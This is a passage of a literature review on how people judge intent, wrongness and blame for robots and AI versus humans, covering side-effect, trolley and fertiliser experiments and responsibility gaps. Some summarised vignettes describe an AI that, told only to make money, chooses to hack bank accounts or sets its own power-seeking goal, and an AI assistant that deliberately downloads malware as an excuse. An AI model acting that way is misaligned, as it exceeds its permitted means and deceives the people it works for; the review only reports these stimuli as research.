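Kegel and Ghanem (2024), in *You Did That on Purpose!*, compared a human agent with a humanoid robot, which has a roughly human shape but is obviously a machine, and an android, which closely resembles a person. They found the side-effect effect for the human and the android but not for the humanoid, and they suggest that the effect will become more relevant as robots become more human-like. Results from two robots are weak evidence of a trend, and an effect can reach statistical significance for one robot but not the other even when its size differs little between them.

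Kegel and Ghanem also ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether participants' other judgments can explain the link between the side effect and their answers about intentionality. None of the existing explanations they tested accounted for this link in the android's case. People may have treated the android like a human for reasons nobody has yet identified.

O'Reilly, Marchesi and Wykowska (2025), in *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, ran seven experiments with stories about a human or a humanoid robot. Some stories described the agent in mentalistic terms, attributing thoughts or attitudes to it, as Knobe's did when the chairman said he didn't care. With this wording, people rated the human's actions as more intentional, and held the human more responsible, when the consequences were bad than when they were good. They also held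 the robot more responsible for bad consequences, but their ratings of how intentional its actions were did not differ between good and bad consequences.

O'Reilly and colleagues then removed the descriptions of mental states and made the question about responsibility clearer, and the pattern reversed. For both robots and humans, people rated actions with good consequences as more intentional than actions with bad ones, and gave more praise than blame. The team's explanation is that people interpret an agent's conduct charitably unless the story gives them a reason not to.

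The two teams disagree less than they seem to. Both found no effect on intentionality for a humanoid robot when the story followed Knobe's pattern, and only Kegel and Ghanem tested an android. More surprisingly, for the human agent, an effect that separates German respondents by 83 points reversed when the story no longer described the agent's state of mind. People must therefore be reacting partly to the chairman's declared indifference in the original story. A researcher who gives a robot the same line has already described it as something that can care or not care.

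Removing the mental language from a story, however, may also leave it unclear whether the agent expected the side effect. Readers could then take the harm for an accident and the benefit for the agent's goal. If so, the reversal partly reflects the difference between accidents and goals, and it is weaker evidence about foreseen side effects. A researcher could test this by keeping an explicit forecast of the side effect in the story and removing only the statement of indifference.

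### Which explanations fit the robot results

Moral valence explains these results worst, because a bad outcome is equally bad whether a human or a humanoid robot causes it and however it is worded, yet people's answers changed in both cases. The bias account also has trouble explaining the humanoid results. People held the robot more responsible for bad consequences without calling its action more intentional, so an urge to hold it responsible was not enough to raise their intentionality ratings. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because O'Reilly and colleagues later had to clarify the responsibility question, and some participants may have been thinking about causation rather than blame.

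The norm account can explain the result for the humanoid if people think that a robot's breaking a norm reveals more about its programmers than about the robot. The reversal is harder to explain. The harmful action still breaks a norm after the rewording, so it should still be the more informative of the two, unless readers no longer believe that the agent broke the norm knowingly.

Accounts based on attitudes fit the results best. If people don't expect a humanoid robot to have feelings about the environment, its indifference is no worse than they expected, and they have no reason to treat harm and help differently. An android may look human enough for people to apply their usual expectations to it. The reversal favours Guglielmo and Malle's version over Pettit and Knobe's. On Pettit and Knobe's default-attitude model, an agent whose attitude is exactly what people expect is equally far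 from the default in both stories, so the effect should vanish, not reverse. If readers instead supply the missing desires themselves, they will usually suppose that the agent wanted the good it did and did not want the harm, which would explain the reversal. The same explanation could be added to the causal account, but the basic form of that account also predicts a smaller effect, not a reversed one.

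This verdict is provisional. Kegel and Ghanem's mediation analysis counts against any simple explanation of the android result, and *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found that people generally ascribed as much knowledge and desire to a robot as to a human. If people see desires in robots as readily as in humans, a lack of perceived desire is less able to explain why the effect is missing for humanoids.

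A better test would vary the description of a single AI agent. An experimenter could tell one group that the farm manager "doesn't care about the river", a second that its objective gives the river no weight, and a third only that it forecast the pollution and planted the crop. All three descriptions could fit the same program, with the same forecast, crop and damage. If people judge intent by what they think the agent wants, the group that reads "doesn't care" should be the most likely to call the pollution intentional. The experimenter would also need to ask each group whether the agent expected the pollution and whether it wanted it. Otherwise, an effect of the wording could be mistaken for a difference in how people judge machines.

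## Harm as a side effect and harm as a means

People call many harms intentional even when nobody aimed at them, so these judgments are weak evidence of whether people accept the doctrine of double effect. A more direct test is to compare how people judge the same death as a means and as a side effect. If they apply the doctrine to machines, they should judge a robot more harshly when its plan requires the victim's death than when it only foresees the death. Several teams have made this comparison, mostly with stories about runaway trains. Their results suggest that people draw the distinction for machines, but two teams have summarised the differences between judgments of humans and machines in opposite ways.

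### The runaway mine train

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues introduced the best-known of these stories in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015). A repairman or a repair robot, depending on the version, is inspecting a switch in a coal mine and sees four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. The train will hit a wall and kill all four unless the agent diverts it onto a side rail, where it would kill one miner working there.

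What that miner's death contributes depends on what slows the train. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, used a wording in which the train loses speed on a long side rail. The four would survive even if the single miner had stayed at home, so his death is a side effect. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, wrote a version in which hitting the miner is what slows the train. If he had stayed at home, the diversion would save nobody, so the agent uses him as a means. (Strictly, the plan needs only his body on the track, which is the closeness problem again.)

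Participants in both studies learned what the agent had decided and said whether the decision was morally wrong. In the means version, 199 people judged one agent first and then the other. The table gives their first judgments next to the 2015 results.

| Called morally wrong | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 story: agent diverts the train | 49% | 13% |
| 2015 story: agent does nothing | 15% | 30% |
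| Means version: agent diverts the train | 39% | 33% |
| Means version: agent does nothing | 14% | 18% |

In 2015, people seemed to judge humans and robots by opposite rules. More of them condemned the repairman for acting than for doing nothing, and the reverse was true of the robot. In the version where the harm was a means, 36% of people called the diversion wrong and 16% called inaction wrong, with no significant difference between human and robot. Blame averaged 41.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 for acting and 21.5 for doing nothing, again regardless of the agent.

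Scheutz and Malle inferred that people hold humans and robots to the same standard when the death is a means, but to different standards when it is a side effect. The figures only partly fit the doctrine of double effect, which predicts that more people will condemn the diversion when the death is a means, whoever the agent is. When the death was a means rather than a side effect, condemnation of the robot's diversion rose from 13% to 33%, but condemnation of the human's fell from 49% to 39%.

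One possible reason is that the 2015 story was ambiguous. Scheutz and Malle warn that readers could take the death either as a side effect or as a means. Participants may have thought that the repairman was using the miner as a means, while the robot was only accepting the miner's death as a side effect. In that case, the 2015 experiment did not compare two agents in the same situation, and the means version changed the story only for people judging the robot. The means version also mentions twice that the four miners would be saved or survive, which the 2015 story did not, and this may have made the diversion more attractive.

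A more serious problem is that the contrast between side effects and means relies on the 2015 result for wrongness, which the same researchers could not reproduce. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz ran three further experiments with 633, 941 and 423 participants, and none showed a reliable difference of this kind. In the third, 25% of people called the human's intervention wrong and 18% called the mechanical robot's wrong, a gap that could easily be chance.

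The results for blame were more consistent. In two of the three experiments, people blamed the human more for acting than for doing nothing, but did not blame the robot more for acting. This difference appeared only when the robot looked mechanical or was described without a picture. When the same description appeared beside a picture of a humanoid robot, people's blame followed much the same pattern as it did for the human.

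Small changes in wording also affected blame. In the first experiment, the difference in blame between the human and the mechanical robot disappeared when the agent decided to "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of to "switch" it. The means version contains the same phrase, so people may have judged human and robot alike in that version partly because of the wording rather than the role of the death.

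### Changing only the role of the death

A better test would vary the victim's role and the type of agent in the same experiment. Hristova and Grinberg, in *Should Robots Kill?*, did this with 159 participants. A loaded trolley is heading for five workers, and the agent can save them only by pressing a button that will cause another worker's death. In the means version, the button releases the safety belt of a worker hanging above the rails, whose body and tools are heavy enough to stop the trolley. In the side-effect version, the button drops a heavy container that stops the trolley, and a worker standing on the container falls and dies.

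The agent was either a man named Cyril, a humanoid robot that thinks and feels as humans do, or an automated system that runs the plant. The table shows how many people said the agent should press the button.

| Agent | Death as a side effect | Death as a means | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 81% | 57% | 24 points |
| Humanoid robot | 84% | 73% | 11 points |
| Automated system | 86% | 73% | 13 points |

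Overall, 84% thought the agent should act when the death was a side effect and 66% when it was a means. People also rated using the worker as a means less permissible (4.0 against 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7) and blamed the agent more for it (3.1 against 2.6). These differences are modest but in the direction that double effect predicts, and their size did not vary significantly with the type of agent.

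The experiment was too small to show whether people draw the distinction equally strongly for all three agents or only half as strongly for the machines. The gap in the table is about twice as large for the human as for either machine, but with roughly 26 people per story, each gap is uncertain by at least 20 points in either direction.

*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested two older stories on 626 students. The trolley dilemma is Foot's tram case with the agent at a switch instead of the controls. In the footbridge dilemma, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing somebody off a bridge into its path. The agent was either a railway worker or "an artificial intelligence program", and students rated its decision from 0 to 100 for morality, permissibility, wrongness and blame.

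In the team's third experiment, 236 students judged both dilemmas. When the agent had acted, the students' average ratings changed as follows between the trolley and the footbridge.

| Rating | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility | 16 points lower | 10 points lower |
| Wrongness | 11 points higher | 11 points higher |
| Blame | 14 points higher | 12 points higher |

The students judged pushing more harshly than switching, and the differences between the human and AI columns are small enough to be due to chance. But the footbridge case tests double effect less precisely than the container case, because it adds physical force against the victim. The story is also odd when the agent is software, because participants had to imagine how a program would push somebody off a bridge.

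Chu and Liu (2023), in *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas*, compared humans and robots in the same two dilemmas and got a different result. People had similar views about what humans and robots should do in the trolley dilemma, but in the footbridge dilemma, more people thought that a robot should act than that a human should. This suggests that people object less to a robot using somebody as a means than to a human doing so.

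These experiments leave little doubt that people judge a machine more harshly for using a victim as a means than for accepting a death as a side effect. It is unclear whether they judge a machine more leniently than a human in either case.

### Why the summaries disagree

*The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reviews the research and reports that people's expectations of humans and robots tend to converge when the death is a side effect and diverge when it is a means, the opposite of the pattern Scheutz and Malle describe. Some of the disagreement comes from the questions researchers asked.

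Komatsu and colleagues separate norm judgments from blame judgments. A norm judgment is about what an agent should or may do, and people can make it before the agent decides. Blame usually comes after the decision, and also depends on the agent's reasons and on whether it could have prevented the harm. Chen and Xie's summary is about norms, whereas Scheutz and Malle measured wrongness and blame after the decision.

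Even two questions about norms can get different answers. Chen and Xie asked 1,002 Americans whether diverting the mine train was permissible and whether the agent should do it. Forty-three said that it was permissible but that the agent should not do it, which is consistent. More surprisingly, 89 said that the agent should do it although it was impermissible. They may have thought that every option in such a dilemma is wrong and that the agent should choose the least bad one. In total, 13% of participants would have seemed to favour the diversion if asked one question and to oppose it if asked the other.

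When the death is a side effect, the choice of question explains most of the conflict between the summaries. Chen and Xie found that, among participants who did not read about the robot's programmers, 71.1% thought the diversion permissible for the repairman and the same share thought it permissible for the robot. 73.1% said the repairman should divert the train and 78.7% said the robot should, a difference that was not significant.

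Komatsu and colleagues show that people can blame a human and a robot differently even when they apply the same norms to both. In their second experiment, the agent can save four miners by opening a chute and dropping a heavy load on to the track, but a worker will fall with it and die. Among Americans, 57% thought this permissible for a human and 55% for a robot. In the American and Japanese samples combined, people blamed the two agents about equally for opening the chute (41 out of 100 for the human and 42 for the robot). But if the agent did nothing, blame averaged 14 for the human and 24 for the robot. The researchers suggest that people can more easily imagine themselves in the human's position and understand why he might not act.

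More Japanese participants thought it permissible for the robot to open the chute (51%) than for the human (40%). This difference is an exception in the mine-train research, and the American results are more typical. In a published chapter with the same title as the means study, Malle and Scheutz (2021) conclude that people impose the same norms on artificial and human agents when asked how the agents should decide.

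Malle and colleagues returned to the question in *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (*Cognition*, 2025). Bonnefon's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI* describes it as a deep exploration of when people judge humans and machines differently for the same decision. Chen and Xie cite it and the team's earlier work for the view that people apply similar norms to humans and robots when harm is a side effect, but blame them differently because they have some sympathy for the human and not for the robot.

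The choice of question does not explain the disagreement about means. Chen and Xie's summary relies on the footbridge result, but Chu and Liu report that people's judgments after the decision matched the norms they had set beforehand. If divergence appeared only when researchers asked about norms, the later judgments should not show it. Zhang and colleagues also asked about the footbridge and found no significant difference between human and AI on any of their four ratings, including permissibility, which is a norm judgment.

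People may still distinguish what an agent should do from what is permissible. Chu and Liu's result concerns what agents should do, and Hristova and Grinberg found a similar tendency when they asked the same question, with 57% saying that the human should act and 73% saying so for each machine. Perhaps people think that a robot has more of a duty to save the larger number, but not more of a right to kill. Hristova and Grinberg's higher permissibility ratings for both machines than for the human are compatible with this idea, because the top of their scale was "it is mandatory". A participant who thought that the robot had to act would have chosen a high number.

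The results so far compare as follows.

| Question | Death as a side effect | Death as a means |
|---|---|---|
| Should the agent act? | No clear difference between human and machine (Chen and Xie; Chu and Liu; Hristova and Grinberg) | More people say yes for robots (Chu and Liu); same direction, not significant (Hristova and Grinberg) |
| Is acting permissible? | Same in the US, more so for robots in Japan (Komatsu and colleagues) | No significant difference (Zhang and colleagues) |
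| Was the decision wrong? | A large difference in 2015, none in three later experiments (Malle and Scheutz) | No significant difference (Scheutz and Malle; Zhang and colleagues) |
| How much blame? | More for a robot that does nothing (Komatsu and colleagues) | No significant difference (Scheutz and Malle; Zhang and colleagues) |

The best-supported difference between humans and machines in these experiments is that people blame a robot more than a human for failing to act, but the difference is small and does not appear every time. In the first of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, students who read only the trolley dilemma blamed the AI more than the human (44 against 32) whether it acted or not. That looks more like a general dislike of AI making such decisions than an objection to inaction. In the third experiment, the difference in blame was not significant, but the students rated the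 AI's decision in the trolley dilemma as less permissible than the human's.

Neither summary is reliable as a general rule about means. The experiments differ in their questions and in whether the agent diverts a train, releases a belt or pushes somebody with its hands. A much larger version of Hristova and Grinberg's experiment, with separate questions about what the agent should do and what it may do, would show whether the results differ because of the question or the story.

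### Do people expect machines to be more utilitarian?

Researchers often interpret the 2015 result as showing that people expect machines to be more utilitarian than humans, meaning more willing to choose whatever saves the most lives. But in train stories, the utilitarian choice is nearly always to act, and the alternative is to do nothing. Someone who blames a robot for letting four miners die may want it to save the larger number, or may think that a robot that does nothing is useless.

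In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues removed the option of doing nothing. In their story, two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into the sea. A human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either the fisherman or the two men who caused the accident. The team ran eight experiments with 3,752 participants in total and a web survey of about 19,000 more.

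In the first experiment, 216 people rated their approval of the rescue on a scale from 1 to 7. When the lifeguard was a robot, approval was 1.0 point higher for saving the fisherman than for saving the two motorboaters. When the lifeguard was human, the difference was 0.3 points and not statistically significant. People objected to the utilitarian choice more when a robot made it, which is the opposite of what the usual interpretation of the 2015 result predicts.

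The preference reversed when everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally to blame, and people then rated the robot's choices highest when they saved more lives. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm matters most in the situation. They found that judgments of humans and robots differed most for the decisions people considered worst.

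The robot's appearance mattered here too, but in a different way than in the mine-train experiments, where people judged only the mechanical-looking robot differently from a human. People judged an android more harshly than a human for saving the motorboaters, but judged a drone more harshly only if they were told that it could think for itself. Neither a human-like body nor a mechanical one consistently brings judgments of a robot closer to judgments of a human.

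The rescue experiments show that concern about who deserves saving can override a preference for saving more lives. An AI agent that only counted lives would ignore that concern, even when it used nobody as a means. The experiments do not test double effect, though, because the lifeguard harms nobody and whoever drowns contributes nothing to the rescue.

The word "expect" adds to the confusion because it can mean either predicting that machines will be utilitarian or wanting them to be. Bonnefon describes work by Myers and Everett in which people predicted that artificial moral advisers would have utilitarian values but were reluctant to take their advice. There is much less evidence that people want machines to be more ready than humans to sacrifice one person for many. This evidence consists mainly of Chu and Liu's footbridge result, the Japanese answers about permissibility, and a 2015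 finding about wrongness that later experiments did not reproduce.

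## What the AI knew and who gets the blame

In the mine-train stories, the agent always knows that diverting the train will kill a miner, so people's answers can't show how much that knowledge matters. Stuart and Kneer varied what the agent knew in *Guilty Artificial Minds* and found that blame for a robot depends mainly on what it knew, as it does for a human. Researchers have since asked whether blaming a robot leads people to blame its makers, owners and users less.

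### The fertiliser experiment

The 513 participants, all in the United States, read about a farming company where "Jarvis" manages the potato fields. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence that can make its own decisions. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser to increase the yield, and the fertiliser pollutes the local groundwater. Jarvis knows this in half the versions and does not in the others. The season then turns out either dry, so that the pollution is severe and many people fall seriously ill, or rainy, so that the fertiliser is too diluted to harm anyone's health. A little over 40 people read each of the twelve versions.

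The pollution is a foreseen side effect when Jarvis knows about it, because the potatoes would grow just as well without it. The illness is closer to a known risk, since it depends on the weather.

Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows each factor's partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the factor explains, setting aside variation explained by the other factors.

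| What varied | Effect on wrongness | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew | 0.189 | 0.219 |
| Employee, company or robot | 0.001 (not significant) | 0.038 |
| Whether people fell ill | 0.018 | 0.002 (not significant) |

Knowledge affected blame far more than anything else. When Jarvis knew about the pollution, average blame was above the midpoint of the scale for the employee, the company and the robot. The company received about as much blame as the employee, and the robot somewhat less than either. This surprised the researchers. A preprint of *Guilty Artificial Minds* had predicted that people would blame the employee most, the company less and the robot least, because they would doubt that a company or a robot really knows things.

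Readers had few such doubts. When told that the robot knew about the pollution, they agreed that it knew. They might have meant this loosely, as a driver might say that a car "wants" to change lanes, so the next screen offered four statements, which were that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in scare quotes), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. Readers' preferences among these statements did not differ significantly between the three agents. If they had thought of the robot's knowledge as a figure of speech, they should have preferred the weaker wordings for the robot.

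Readers were much less willing to say Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater. Average agreement was below the midpoint for every agent, although it was higher when Jarvis knew. So people seem able to blame a machine for a side effect without thinking the machine aimed at it. The preprint also lists a question about whether Jarvis polluted the groundwater intentionally, which would have tested the side-effect effect directly, but its summary of the results omits the answers.

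### Less blame when people fall ill

People usually blame someone more when a careless act ends badly than when luck prevents the harm. Participants in the fertiliser experiment judged the employee and the company this way, at least when Jarvis did not know about the pollution. But they blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect.

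The statistical support is modest. The difference in blame was barely significant among people who read about a robot that knew (p = 0.047) and not significant among those who read about a robot that did not know (p = 0.078). About 45 people read each version. There is stronger evidence (p < 0.001) that the outcome affected blame differently for different agents, but that could be true even if blame for the robot had stayed level while blame for the employee and the company rose.

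The inverse outcome effect is best treated as an interesting result from one experiment, because other experiments do not clearly support it. Kneer and Stuart's later study of the same farm, described below, also varied whether people fell ill, but all 347 participants judged a robot. The outcome had no significant effect on how much they blamed it (p = 0.42). *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes an experiment by Hong in which 248 participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident. Blame increased with the severity of the accident, which is the usual pattern.

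The preprint offers three explanations for this finding. The researchers favour the idea that people are trying to avoid a responsibility gap, where somebody has been hurt but no person answers for it. Blaming the robot would end the search for a responsible person too early. When nobody has been hurt, there is no such search, so people can blame the robot freely.

A second explanation is that people use blame to teach. They blame the robot after a near miss because they want it to behave better next time, but after a disaster they would rather teach the human whose conduct they see as the true cause.

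The third explanation is that people want to make an example of somebody. Publicly unplugging a guilty robot would not deter other robots, so people look for a human instead. The researchers doubt this explanation because it doesn't account for why people blame the robot so heavily when no harm occurs. The published paper discusses only the search for a responsible human.

All three explanations imply that when people fall ill, blame should move to the humans around the robot. The experiment couldn't test this because participants rated only Jarvis. A simpler explanation is that people may have blamed the knowing robot less because they credited it with slightly less knowledge when its fertiliser made people ill (p = 0.053), though the lower knowledge ratings would still need explaining. If the drop in blame is real, developers who use blame as a training signal would get the weakest signal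 after the worst outcomes.

### What a robot has to understand

The fertiliser story told readers outright that the robot knew, so they may have just repeated what they had read. Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* provides some evidence against this. In its version of the story, which tests for recklessness, the robot is aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser will pollute the groundwater and uses it anyway.

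Participants read about one of three robots. The simplest has concepts such as "potato", "dollar" and "yield", but none of pollution or human health. The second has those concepts too, can hold a conversation, and forms hypotheses about what people think and feel (theory of mind). The third also has something like emotions, and learned "distress" from a low battery or an overheated motor.

People were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting the neighbours' health at risk, and they blamed it less. They judged the other two robots alike, so adding emotions made no difference. The effect was very large for perceived knowledge (partial eta squared 0.347) and substantial for blame (0.131).

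This seems a sensible way to judge. A robot with no concept of human health may have a forecast of pollution, but it can hardly foresee illness. The description of the simplest robot is slightly incoherent, though, because the robot is said to be aware of a chance of pollution but to have no concept of pollution.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that theory of mind is the threshold for blame. Their experiment does not isolate theory of mind, because the second robot could also converse and had the two concepts the first robot lacked. Those concepts alone might have been enough for people to blame it.

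Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, changed how much of a mind people saw in an AI without changing what it could predict. In one experiment, 163 participants read about an AI that gave high-status people priority for vaccines, or one that censored important news. Some were told that the AI was called Tay and was a tall 30-year-old man with a dog, who enjoyed hiking and whose favourite film was *Star Wars*. They saw more of a mind in it and blamed it more. Their average blame rating was 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.4 for the unnamed program.

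Tay's hobbies are not evidence of what it foresaw. A company could therefore increase the blame on its software just by giving it a name and a personality, which might or might not reduce the blame on the company.

Joo's results depend on how blame was measured. When participants rated each party separately, they blamed the programmers and the company no less for Tay than for the unnamed program, and if anything slightly more. In another experiment, 101 people had to divide 100% of the responsibility after an AI showed a violent video to a three-year-old. Giving this AI a name, a guitar and "situational awareness" raised its share from 6% to 10%, while the company's share fell from 29% to 23%. But because the shares had to add up to 100%, a larger share for the AI had to reduce someone else's. Both differences were only just significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences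 in the predicted direction. In all three of Joo's studies, people blamed the AI much less than the company.

Kneer and Stuart also report that people excuse a company when its robot is more sophisticated. Participants rated the farming company as more reckless, and its decision to use Jarvis as more wrong, when Jarvis was the simplest robot. The difference in blame was not quite significant (p = 0.055). Kneer and Stuart take this as a sign that people shift blame from the owner to the machine. But participants could equally be judging only the owner, and blaming the company with the better robot less because it is more careless to put a robot with no concept of human health in charge of fertiliser.

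### When the programmers come into view

Chen and Xie found that just mentioning a robot's programmers changes what people think is permissible for the robot to do. Their mine-train experiment had two groups of roughly 250 people each, in addition to those that judged the repairman or the robot. One group judged the same robot but was also told that the company's engineers had programmed it. The other judged whether it was permissible for the engineers to program the robot to divert the train, and whether they should.

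| Who is judged | Diversion is permissible | Diversion should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The share who thought the diversion permissible was nine points lower when the robot was described as programmed by engineers than when it was described on its own (p = 0.029), even though people could have guessed that any robot has a programmer. The gap between the robot on its own and the engineers was about as large but fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). When asked whether the diversion should happen, people were clearly stricter about both the programmed robot and the engineers than about the robot on its own, but not significantly stricter than about the repairman. The evidence that people hold programmers to a higher standard than a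 human on the spot is therefore weaker than the evidence that mentioning programmers makes people stricter about robots.

Chen and Xie suggest two reasons. The first is that engineers set a standing rule for every future train, whereas a repairman makes a single terrible choice. The second is that people may object to leaving such decisions to a machine at all. The participants' written explanations give some support to the second reason. Among those who judged the programmed robot, 12.4% mainly objected that robots are not moral agents, compared with 7.6% of those who judged the robot alone. But only 5.6% of those who judged the engineers mainly raised this objection, even though they were the ones considering whether to delegate the decision. The standing rule therefore seems to explain judgments of the engineers better. These figures are tentative because the researchers used a language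 model to sort the explanations and had not planned this analysis in advance.

The story doesn't specify whether the engineers wrote an explicit rule or trained the robot on data. People may be less strict about trained behaviour that no engineer chose directly, and most current AI agents learn their behaviour through training.

### A harmless goal and an illegal method

Chen and Xie asked about norms, while Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied blame after a harm. In their story, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI does so by hacking into bank accounts. The AI's plan depends on taking the account holders' money, so their losses are not a side effect of it. From the user's point of view, however, the losses are a harm that was not part of the instruction.

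In the first study, 50 participants rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100. They blamed the AI more (78 against 45), saw it as more of a cause (80 against 42), and thought it was better able to foresee the outcome (68 against 38). Later studies varied who chose the goal and the method, and then swapped the roles of human and AI. The table shows average blame.

| Version of the story | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
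|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| Human tells AI to make money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells human to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells human to make money, human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

When the instruction was harmless, people put most of the blame on whoever chose the illegal method. They blame a human who decides to hack more than an AI that makes the same decision (94 versus 74). Acting on an order reduces the blame far more for an AI, to 47, than for a human, to 87. Carro and Lagnado think the reason is autonomy, because people assume that a human could have refused.

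People did not always blame a more autonomous AI more. They blamed an AI that developed a desire for power and set its own goal no more than one that was told to make money and chose the method itself. Users who asked only for money still received about 50 points of blame, so people evidently didn't regard a harmless instruction as a complete defence.

Carro and Lagnado then added the company that developed the AI. In the version with the harmless instruction, the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. People saw the developer as a major cause and rated the user lower than before, even though the new story also said the user had left the AI unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

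Describing the AI differently had an even more striking effect. When the story divided it into a language model that planned the theft and a software tool that carried it out, average blame on the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user's conduct was the same. Some of the fall may be due to differences between the participants, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and those who read the divided version were older on average. Most AI agents consist of several components, so a company or a lawyer could choose to describe them as one system or as several. When the user had ordered the hacking, dividing the AI made almost no difference.

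In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) examined cases in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harm. Their three studies, with 628 participants, used stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. People blamed an agent that broke a norm more than one that followed the norms, and this difference was about the same for humans and machines. In the third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whichever one was the machine.

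That seems to conflict with Carro and Lagnado, who found that adding a human reduced blame only for the other human. Differences between the stories may explain the conflicting results. Meier and colleagues' agents act separately, so a fault in one can make the other look less important. In the bank story, the AI carries out the theft in both versions, so a developer's carelessness doesn't reduce the AI's role.

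### Punishing a machine

People blame machines, and many also want to punish them, while doubting that punishment would do any good. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,315 Americans about offences committed by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine and war. They repeated the survey with a demographically representative sample of 244.

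On a four-point scale starting at 0, participants thought the machines deserved moderate punishment (an average of 1.4, compared with 2.4 for humans) but were barely aware of what they had done (0.5, compared with 1.9). In the fertiliser experiment, by contrast, people thought robots knew about as much as humans did. This may be partly because the fertiliser story stated what the robot knew.

People who judged a machine recommended punishing it after reading about its offence. Yet before reading the story, they had said on average that punishment would not deter the machine from future offences or provide retribution, which means giving a wrongdoer the suffering they deserve. They had also opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay compensation, or have the physical independence that a criminal punishment might take away.

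People with more faith that a machine could be reformed did not want to punish it more (r = −0.02). Those who thought punishment would deter the machine did want more of it (r = 0.34), as did those who thought it would provide retribution (r = 0.28). This suggests that people don't want to punish machines just as a way of repairing them, such as by reprogramming, although they did believe that a machine could learn from its mistakes.

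These correlations reduce the contradiction somewhat, because the people most eager to punish were also less doubtful about the point of punishment, but they don't remove it. According to Lima and colleagues, most participants wanted some punishment whether or not it would work. The researchers suggest that people may want to show other humans that the act was wrong, or may feel that a bad outcome must come from a bad agent. Nobody has yet tested either idea on machines.

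Participants thought that the machine was responsible and deserved punishment, and they thought the same of the manufacturer and the other humans and organisations connected with it. They assigned more responsibility to a human supervisor when the machine was supervised, and more to the other parties when it was fully autonomous.

### Do people leave a responsibility gap?

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) explains that the argument for responsibility gaps has two premises. The first is that a machine that learns and makes its own decisions can't be morally responsible for them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that only something that can be punished can be responsible, and that a machine can't be punished because it can't suffer. The second premise is that sometimes no human can fairly be held responsible either, because people are responsible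 only for what they can control, and nobody fully controls or predicts a system that continues to learn. Sparrow compares blaming the system's programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. If both premises hold, there are some harms for which no one can fairly be blamed.

Critics mostly dispute the premise about humans. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) cites Köhler and colleagues' argument that the ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover most of these cases. Lima and colleagues cite Henrik Sætra's argument that people who choose to deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible for that choice.

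Foreseen side effects are a difficult case for people who believe in a responsibility gap, because the machine's forecast shows that the harm was predictable. If the farm robot's forecast of pollution was in a log that the owner could have read, not reading it looks like ordinary negligence. The argument for a gap is stronger when the forecast exists only inside a model in a form nobody can interpret, or when the agent acts before anyone could intervene.

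Experiments can show whether people find someone or something to blame, but not whether that blame is fitting. Sparrow expected people to balk at holding robots morally responsible, but the evidence is against him. Kneer and Christen even found no gap in total responsibility, as people assigned about as much for a war crime when the pilot was a machine as when the pilot was human.

This offers little reassurance to anyone who accepts that machines can't be responsible. On that view, blaming a machine is wasted, and if people would otherwise have blamed a guilty human, the machine has made accountability worse. John Danaher, another philosopher, describes a related problem called the retribution gap, in which people want someone to punish but nobody deserves punishment. He fears they will then punish the wrong target, or that companies will encourage them to blame the robot. Lima and colleagues'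 results fit his account of what people want.

People can also blame machines that had nothing to do with the harm. In one of Manoli and colleagues' experiments, an assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. Participants thought worse of AIs in general when the assistant was an AI, but they did not think worse of humans in general when the assistant was human.

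The evidence that companies escape blame by using AI, as Danaher fears, is fairly weak. It rests mainly on Kneer and Stuart's result, which was not quite significant, and on Joo's experiments, in which the shares of blame had to total 100%. There is better evidence that users escape some blame, but in Carro and Lagnado's experiment it shifted to the developer, who had skipped the tests and arguably deserved it. That shift doesn't create a responsibility gap, because the blame still falls on a human.

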